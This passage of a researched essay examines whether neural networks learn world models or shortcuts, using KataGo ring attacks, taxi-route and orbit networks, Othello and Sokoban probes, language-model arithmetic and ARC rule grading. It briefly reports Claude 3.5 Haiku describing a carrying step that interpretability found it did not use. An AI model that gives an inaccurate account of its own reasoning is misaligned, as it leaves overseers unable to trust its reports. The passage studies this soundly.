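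Sometimes training doesn't determine which goal is the right one. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the trainer wanted them to find lines or yellow things, and the training could have been the same in either case.

### How a weak strategy beats superhuman Go programs

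The agents in these games had modest abilities, but Go can be used to test whether a far stronger agent outgrows its shortcuts. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human.

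Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. The first version learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. This version won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing at such moments, the trick failed in all 1,000 games.

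They repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and found another weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, more than it needs to play at a superhuman level, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

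The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs who would have had no chance against KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, so the weakness was not limited to one network.

KataGo had a world model in the ordinary sense. Its programmers had built in the rules of Go, so it could compute exactly how each move would change the board. No program can look ahead to the end of every possible game, so KataGo used its network to evaluate the positions where it stopped looking. Those evaluations were excellent for nearly all the positions that arise when two strong programs play each other, but badly wrong for rings of stones. An agent can thus predict every next state perfectly and still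 depend on a shortcut to decide which states are good.

### Why the repairs to Go did not hold

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the improved network.

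*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) extended the attacks to later networks, which had trained on more of these positions. Each row below gives results for one network against an attacker trained or adapted to beat it. One figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| KataGo network | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
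|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The figures show that KataGo had not learned a general rule about rings, even though the May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attacks that beat its predecessor. They don't show whether KataGo was becoming easier or harder to beat over time, because the attackers received different amounts of training.

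Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough repair. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the latest KataGo. The final KataGo nearly always beat the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the repair had some effect. Human players found the new rings barely different from the old ones and no harder to defend against.

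One possible explanation was the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyzes the board by combining information from small patches, and its developer suggested that it had learned a local method of judging whether a group was safe that failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players and still lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack. They now suspect that the weakness comes from training by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never have its mistakes exploited, because its opponent makes the same ones.

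That would explain why placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped so much in CoinRun, while training on ring positions helped so little in Go. A coin can be in only a limited number of places, and random placement covers them all. Rings vary in size, shape and contents, and an attacker can search for the variants that training left out. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the experiments don't show whether the networks of 2025 and 2026 share the weakness. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but the result with the transformer program gives little reason to think that this change would be enough to remove the weakness.

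### Taxi directions from an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used taxi journeys in Manhattan to test whether predicting what comes next demands more understanding than choosing good moves. It might seem to, because a predictor has to get everything right, not just the parts that matter for winning. The researchers represented the street map as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The networks were trained only to predict the next item in such lists, without access to the map.

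Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and they produced a complete legal route between new pairs of places at least 96% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. The researchers could also work out the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity more than 90% of the time.

Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, though. The paper illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions. An evaluator has to ask about long sequences of moves to detect that the program isn't tracking the board. A column containing 3 disks has room for 997 more, and a column containing 5 has room for 995, so the shortest sequence that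 tells them apart is 996 disks dropped into that column.

Vafa and colleagues based two tests on a classic theorem that, for any two different states of such a rule-governed system, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. They treated a network as allowing a sequence if the network gave every turn in the sequence a probability above 1%.

- Compression: take two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The network should allow the same continuations after both. A pair scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
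- Distinction: take routes that lead to different states, and look at the shortest continuations that are legal from the first but not from the second. Recall is the share of these that the network also allows only from the first. Precision is the share of the differences the network makes that are real.

The researchers also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The last column shows how often the networks still produced a legal route when this probability was 10%.

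| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Legal routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

Even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the success rate of the network trained on shortest routes from 99% to 69%. The training routes averaged about 40 items, so roughly a third of journeys would have included at least one detour. That is close to the 31% that failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

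The distinction scores may slightly underrate this network. A driver with a perfect map who suggested only sensible routes would give very low probabilities to legal but pointless turns, which would lower the recall score. But that driver would have no trouble after a detour, so the detour test is better evidence that the network lacked a usable map.

The researchers collected thousands of routes generated by the networks and tried to draw a street map that fit them, to see what map the directions implied. They added false streets only when real ones could not account for a route. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

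The impossible map shown in the paper came from the network trained on random wandering, which was also the one that coped with detours. It still produced legal routes 97% of the time when half its turns were random, and 74% when three quarters were. The other networks also implied incoherent maps, but this one's performance shows that a map can look absurd as a whole and still be good enough for navigation. Many of the false streets may come from rare errors that seldom matter on any single journey.

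The dependence on familiar routes largely disappeared only in the network trained on random wandering. This network also had the most data, but quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the network in the middle row had 14 times as much data as the first and did no better. The routes of a wandering taxi constantly show what happens after a wrong turn, which the best routes never do. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on artificially generated games coped with forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

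### Orbits without gravity

A street map is a long list of facts, and a network could get most of them right and some wrong. A planet's motion around a star follows from one short law, so a network that had found the law should apply it everywhere. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the early 1600s and could predict them accurately. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns the force law that Newton found.

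"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" describes a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted a planet's next position from its past positions, with an average squared error about one six-thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. The paper introduces a method called the inductive bias probe to find out how the transformer did this. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data fit many. A physicist shown a few measurements would try rules based on mass, distance and velocity, and a network that had learned Newton's laws should prefer the same kinds of rules.

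The probe is easiest to follow in a world with a few states. One of the study's examples is a walker on a line of five positions that steps left, steps right or stays put. The network first learns to predict legal steps. The researchers then give each position a label, 0 or 1, at random, and train a copy of the network on 100 examples of walks with the label of the position where each walk ends. Finally they record which labels the copy predicts for new walks, and they repeat the whole procedure with 100 different sets of labels. Two measures summarise the results:

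- R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)
- D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

The first measure, R-IB, tests whether the network treats sequences that end in the same state alike. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that keeps track of position should give them the same label. The second, D-IB, tests whether the network distinguishes sequences that end in different states. A network that always predicted 0 would have a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB, so both measures are necessary. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

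On the five-position line, a transformer whose predicted steps were always legal scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary after each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer evidently predicted legal steps without consistently tracking position, which is possible because the three middle positions allow exactly the same steps.

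Othello networks similarly tended to learn only as much about the board as their training required. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often made mistakes that did not change which moves were legal. They were also more likely to confuse two boards with the same legal moves than two with different ones.

The Othello scores also reveal a limit of the probe, whose random labels may be a poor guide to how well a network answers questions that people would actually ask about a board. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored no better for respecting states than one with no previous training (0.70 against 0.71), and worse for distinguishing them (0.62 against 0.84). But when both learned to judge which colour had more pieces, the one with Othello training was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Across the five designs compared,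 better probe scores went with better results on such questions, though the correlation ranged from about 0.5 to 0.97.

### Five laws for one force

For orbits, the researchers could ask directly about gravity. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the orbit network further to predict this force, and then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including:

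- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. For comparison, the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar known cases, and the formula search then recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

The comparison method had an advantage, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit round a heavy star, and the network saw only positions. To address this, the researchers included two known forces from each test orbit in the extra training. Since the masses never change, these were enough to work out how the force should vary along the rest of the orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. It produced F ∝ m₁/e^r, which gets weaker with distance, as it should, but is still wrong.

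This is strong evidence that the network did not use Newton's law to predict forces, but weaker evidence that it contained five laws of its own. A formula search always returns a formula, and if the predictions are poor, the formula will fit their errors, which differ between samples. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

### Training a network to find the force

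In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to details of the training. The orbit network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training, its representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. The network never fully learned where the bins lay in space. A simple formula fitted to its representation of the bins accounted for only 86% of the variation in their true positions. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

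They made three changes:

1. They gave the network ordinary numerical coordinates instead of symbols.
2. They added small random errors to the past positions during training. Without this, mistakes built up as the network predicted further ahead, and its planets fell into the sun or flew away.
3. They let the network see only the last two positions instead of a hundred.

With only the first two changes, the network behaved like Kepler. The researchers could read the dimensions of each ellipse from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. With the third change, they could read the force better than the dimensions, and its R² rose to about 0.999.

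The mathematics explains why a shorter memory would have this effect. If **r** is a planet's position, **a** its acceleration and Δt the time between observations, then for small Δt

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. Everything else depends on the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse, so to predict well it has to calculate something very close to the force. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit the curve and extend it.

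The result shows that transformers can represent Newtonian forces, but it doesn't fully answer the earlier experiment. Liu and colleagues used a single star with a fixed mass, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position. They also looked for the force inside the network rather than training the network to predict forces in new solar systems. Finally, their choice of a two-step memory built in the fact that Newton's laws need only position and velocity, which somebody investigating an unknown law would not know.

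The network with the longer memory also made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to small errors. Training that rewards only accuracy would therefore favour Kepler's method, much as it favoured the lamp over the rods. Knowing the force should help if something disturbs the orbit. If a passing rocket nudged the planet, the network with a short memory would need only two new observations to predict the new path, while the other would be fitting one ellipse to parts of two. Liu and colleagues expect such an advantage in unfamiliar conditions, but they present it as speculation.

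### From small models to large ones

The taxi and orbit networks were each trained on a single kind of data, and only to predict the next turn or the next position. A large language model is trained on text about almost everything, including street maps and physics textbooks, so it might develop models of the world that the small networks' training didn't require, or at least encounter the relevant laws in its training text.

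Both teams led by Vafa tested their ideas on large models. In the earlier study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people in three seats when the clues determined the answer. But it scored only 0.21 on the compression test. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. The inconsistency is real, but the model dates from 2023 and had to judge each statement separately.

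In the later study, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict its size at the other 440. Most of their answers were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without explaining what they were, so the models had to recognise an inverse-square law from ten numbers and then calculate hundreds of values. A model could fail at either step while representing gravity correctly. The experiment covered five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

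Size alone doesn't remove the problem, since KataGo was vastly better than its human opponents and still misjudged rings of stones. But the training of large and small models differs in variety as well as size, and the right kind of variety helped in the CoinRun and Manhattan experiments. The results from small networks are therefore more useful for identifying which tests can mislead than for predicting how often large models will fail them.

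## Looking inside networks that succeed

The tests so far judge an agent by its behaviour. Researchers can also record all the activity inside a neural network while it works, and change any part of that activity. If understanding depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, as Block argued, studying the network's activity in this way should be more informative than another test score.

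### Reading the activity and changing it

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. To probe a network, a researcher runs it on many cases, records the activations, and trains a small separate program, the probe, to work out some fact about the world from them. The simplest kind is a linear probe. For activations **g**, it gives each possible answer *k* a score

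*l*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **g**

where **w**ₖ is a list of weights learned for that answer, and it picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe is right on new cases, the activations contain information about the fact.

The researcher can then change the activations so that they indicate a different answer, for example by adding **w**ₖ to **g**. If the network relies on those activations to represent the world, it should now act as though the world had changed.

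Probing alone does little to show that a network uses the information a probe finds. Suppose a network in the room with two levers has learned to follow the lamps, and a researcher trains a probe to tell which lever the rods connect to the latch. The probe could be right in 95% of trials by picking up which lamp is lit. Even if it did pick up the rods, it would show only that information about them had passed through the network, which might still choose by the lamp. The Manhattan taxi networks are a real example, since probes could usually locate the taxi even in networks that failed after a detour.

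A powerful probe might also compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. Richens and colleagues point out that it can be unclear whether a world model is in the agent, the probe, or the two together. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and check how well the same probe does on an untrained network.

### How language models do sums

Yudkowsky's imaginary calculators stored every sum separately, while schoolchildren learn a procedure that works for any numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for either method in four language models, focusing on Llama3-8B. They used problems such as 226 − 68, with both numbers and the answer between 0 and 1,000.

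To find the parts of the model that mattered, the researchers ran it on a problem with the answer 158 and replaced the activity of a single component with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. A component was important if this made the model favour 38 over 158. They then replaced everything outside the important components with its average activity. The important components, together known as a circuit, still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

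In the layers that produced the answer, each operation needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features of a single number, such as whether it was even.

Such crude rules can together produce an exact answer. In a simplified example, one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers from 140 to 165. Many answers satisfy each rule, but only 158 satisfies all three. In the model, each neuron raises the right answer's score a little, and together they usually raise it above all others.

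This is a collection of heuristics, far more compact than a table of stored sums. A table of every addition with a total of 1,000 or less would have about 500,000 entries, while the circuit for addition used about 3,200 neurons in the layers that produce the answer.

The 96% measures how much the circuit explains, whatever method it uses. The evidence for heuristics comes from what its neurons do. An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of pattern that the researchers had defined. When they switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. They also switched off neurons belonging to several of the patterns that a particular problem fitted. In a model called Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost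 to zero. No single figure gives the share of correct answers due to heuristics, but these experiments are strong evidence that the heuristics are not incidental.

The problems the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, so a lack of matching heuristics does not seem to explain the errors. However, the neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong. In saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training, the heuristics build up gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

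These models read each number up to some limit as a single symbol, so the digits are not separate in the input, which makes carrying difficult. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Because single neurons in such models often serve several unrelated purposes, they trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret, and traced which features influenced which. They tested their explanations by changing features in the original model.

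For 36 + 59, the model worked along two paths at once:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and got a sum near 92.
- The other path fixed the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and got a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

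*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the stored combinations shortcuts and criticises the model's explanation for leaving them out. But the approximate size of a sum and its last digit together determine the sum, so these are not shortcuts in the sense that following the lamp is. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. It is better described as a correct method that differs from the one taught in schools, though it includes the table of single-digit sums that children memorise.

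This method is less general than the school method, though, because the estimate must be accurate to within 5 however large the numbers are. For two six-digit numbers, the error must be less than 5 in a total of up to two million. The analysis of 36 + 59 doesn't show what the model does with numbers that large.

The rule for last digits also applies outside explicit addition problems, where a stored answer to "36 + 59" would not help. The feature that combines 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The feature also helped predict times in a table of astronomical measurements.

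Researchers studying other language models have also found a more unified method than a collection of heuristics. Lindsey and colleagues cite a study in which one of the mechanisms for addition represents numbers partly as positions on circles and adds them much like hours on a clock. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be a separate narrow rule or part of such a method, and sorting neurons by the patterns they respond to may not show which.

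The model's explanation is harder to defend than its arithmetic because it describes carrying a 1, a step the analysis did not find. The analysis is incomplete, so the model may also have carried, but the identified paths reached 95 without doing so.

### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that a network can represent its world comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games of random play to predict legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, such as A4, with no rules and no picture of the board.

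The network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games that included this opening was still only 0.02%.

A probe with two layers could tell from the activations whether a square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong 26% of the time. (Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves.)

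The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The network could not have seen those boards in training, so it must have been using its representation of the squares to predict legal moves.

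Earlier linear probes, trained to identify discs as black or white, had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Converting this to black or white depends on whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do that conversion. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, and adding their weights to the activations changed the network's moves as effectively as the earlier method.

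Whether this counts as a world model depends on the definition. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes one as "a representation or a mapping of a world", which the stored board clearly is. Richens and colleagues say a world model must also predict the next state. The Othello network comes close to meeting this stricter definition, because it computes the new board when given another move. But the experiments don't show that it computes the results of possible moves before they appear in its input.

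### A board computed by narrow rules

A person following an Othello game from a list of moves would probably update the board after each one. The network cannot do this because it has eight layers, and Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take a layer for each move, and a game can have 60.

Nikankin and colleagues cite an analysis concluding that the network uses many heuristics instead. One neuron, for instance, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, but only when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. This rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, and it is sometimes wrong even on these squares, in which case later layers correct the mistake. Hundreds of other neurons each detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. The analysis could not rule out that the network also has a more general method.

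A network can therefore represent something accurately without computing it by a general method. The Othello network chooses moves using a nearly perfect representation of the board, which it seems to build from a collection of heuristics. If so, it has both a model and a collection of heuristics.

The network doesn't always need the whole board, either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the full board became correct. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the represented board still changed the network's moves in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network apparently uses both the board and the simpler rules. This may help explain why Vafa and colleagues' further training brought out board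 errors that tended not to affect which moves were legal.

### Planning without a built-in planner

Representing the current state of a board is easier than working out a future one. Sokoban is a puzzle that requires looking ahead, because the player must push four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a world model or a planning procedure. Its three layers ran three times before each move, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before starting. This improvement could be a sign of planning or of a complicated set of habits, the same uncertainty that researchers faced when they used the two-step task with animals.

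The researchers guessed that a planning agent would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Linear probes identified both from the activations far better than similar probes given only a picture of the puzzle. The probes' predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the agent began with an obvious route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and formed a longer one.

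To test whether these plans controlled the agent, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and an arrow at the start of the long one. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights. The table gives the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route.

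| Layer edited | Walking route, plan edited | Walking route, random edit | Box route, plan edited | Box route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The comparison with random edits matters because they alone sent the agent the long way in about 30% of the walking levels. Their effect also varied a great deal from one set of weights to another. Editing the plan still worked much better in every case, and the altered plans that the probes detected afterwards followed the long route.

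Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their experiments are strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which a plan changed for the better. Bush and colleagues also show the agent replanning when walls appeared or disappeared mid-level, which is similar to the test of removing a walkway while a mouse watches. Here too, they give selected examples rather than success rates.

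The agent's design may have made planning easier to learn. Its activations form a grid the same size as the board, so each square matches a position in the grid. The researchers also found evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether an agent with a general design would learn to plan in any environment.

A language model provides similar evidence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for words that could end the second line, such as "rabbit", were often active before it began that line. Lindsey and colleagues activated features for a different word in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time, often rewriting the whole line to lead up to it. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may have missed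 some plans.

They also asked the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas were active before it answered Austin, and replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. But they also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. Step-by-step reasoning and a memorised association both contributed to the correct answer.

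### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argued in 2025 that networks with identical outputs can differ greatly in how orderly they are inside. They compared small networks that drew the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variations they liked, and others were trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture. Changing a single connection in a bred network could alter one meaningful part of the picture, for example by opening the skull's mouth. Similar changes to the trained networks tended to distort several parts at once.

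These networks produced the same pictures, so no test of the pictures could distinguish them. The difference appears only when somebody changes the network, and it would matter if the network had to learn a new picture from the old one. However, these networks were tiny and each drew only one picture. The experiment does not test the conjecture that large models trained on varied data are similarly disorderly.

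### What the methods can miss

Researchers usually find only what they look for. Anyone who tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the Othello network represented the board poorly. Nikankin and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they defined their types of heuristic by what people find recognisable, which may not match the distinctions the model makes.

Intervening on the network doesn't remove this problem. In the network that follows the lamps, the probe appears to detect the rods but really detects the lamps. Adding the probe's weights for "left" to the network's activations would make it pull the left lever, which would also happen if the network represented the rods and the edit changed their represented position. To avoid mistaking lamps for rods, the researcher would have to train the probe on trials in which the two often disagree, separating cue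 from cause as carefully as in an experiment on behaviour.

Edits can also push a network into states it would never reach by itself. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. They suggest that when an edit has to be this strong, the features may be only part of the mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and that a person needs several hours to understand how the model handles a prompt of a few dozen words. The evidence therefore supports an explanation of how a model reached one answer much better than a claim that the model contains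 no other mechanisms. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

Richens and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Researchers often conclude that a network has a world model if, after they edit its representation of the world, it behaves appropriately for the edited world. But Richens and Everitt proved that behaving well under such changes requires a causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that using this behavior as the criterion therefore comes close to assuming that the network has a causal model, and so risks circular reasoning.

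The objection is weaker where researchers measure the behaviour instead of assuming it. Li and colleagues could have found that their edits had no effect on the Othello network's moves, so the fall from 2.68 errors to 0.12 is a real discovery about how it chooses them. It is circular to treat success on a limited set of edits as proof of a complete causal model, because that assumes the network would respond just as well to all the edits nobody tried. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time, in a game with fixed rules.

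## Tests of large language models and of the reasons they give

Evaluators outside the leading AI companies can rarely edit the activity inside a language model, because the companies keep the networks private. But unlike a horse or a Go program, a language model can describe how it reached an answer. Evaluators can grade the description along with the answer if they can check whether the description is true.

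### Right answers from unintended rules

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet built the puzzles around ideas that seem to come naturally to people, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. An unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 later scored 88%, which many people took as a breakthrough in abstract reasoning.

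Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, examined the rules behind such scores. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles with 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They gave the puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. In the text version, the models received each grid as rows of digits that stood for colours. The researchers graded every rule by hand as intended if it captured the concept, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them.

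In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured squares and the answer is the colour in the middle. One person wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." The model o3 gave much the same rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Gemini gave a rule very similar to Claude's, and both of these models produced the correct grid.

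Claude's rule can succeed by coincidence. In the invented row 2 4 6, every number appears once and the second smallest, 4, is also in the middle. If the same colours came in the order 4 2 6, the rule would still give 4, but the middle colour would be 2. The rule is a shortcut because it depends on the size of the digits, which are arbitrary labels for colours.

The table shows how often each solver produced the correct grid and how the researchers graded the rules given with those correct grids. The models worked from digits and could run Python code, while the people, recruited online for an earlier study, worked from pictures.

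| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because many people gave an unclear rule or none. It rises to 9% if we exclude those answers, and to 26% if we assume, implausibly, that all of them were based on an unintended or incorrect rule.

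When the models saw pictures instead of digits, their scores fell to 29% for o3, 7% for Claude and 6% for Gemini. Yet o3 stated the intended rule 40% of the time, Claude 14% and Gemini 24%, each more often than it produced the right grid. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Judging by scores alone would have overrated their grasp of the concepts with digits and underrated it with pictures.

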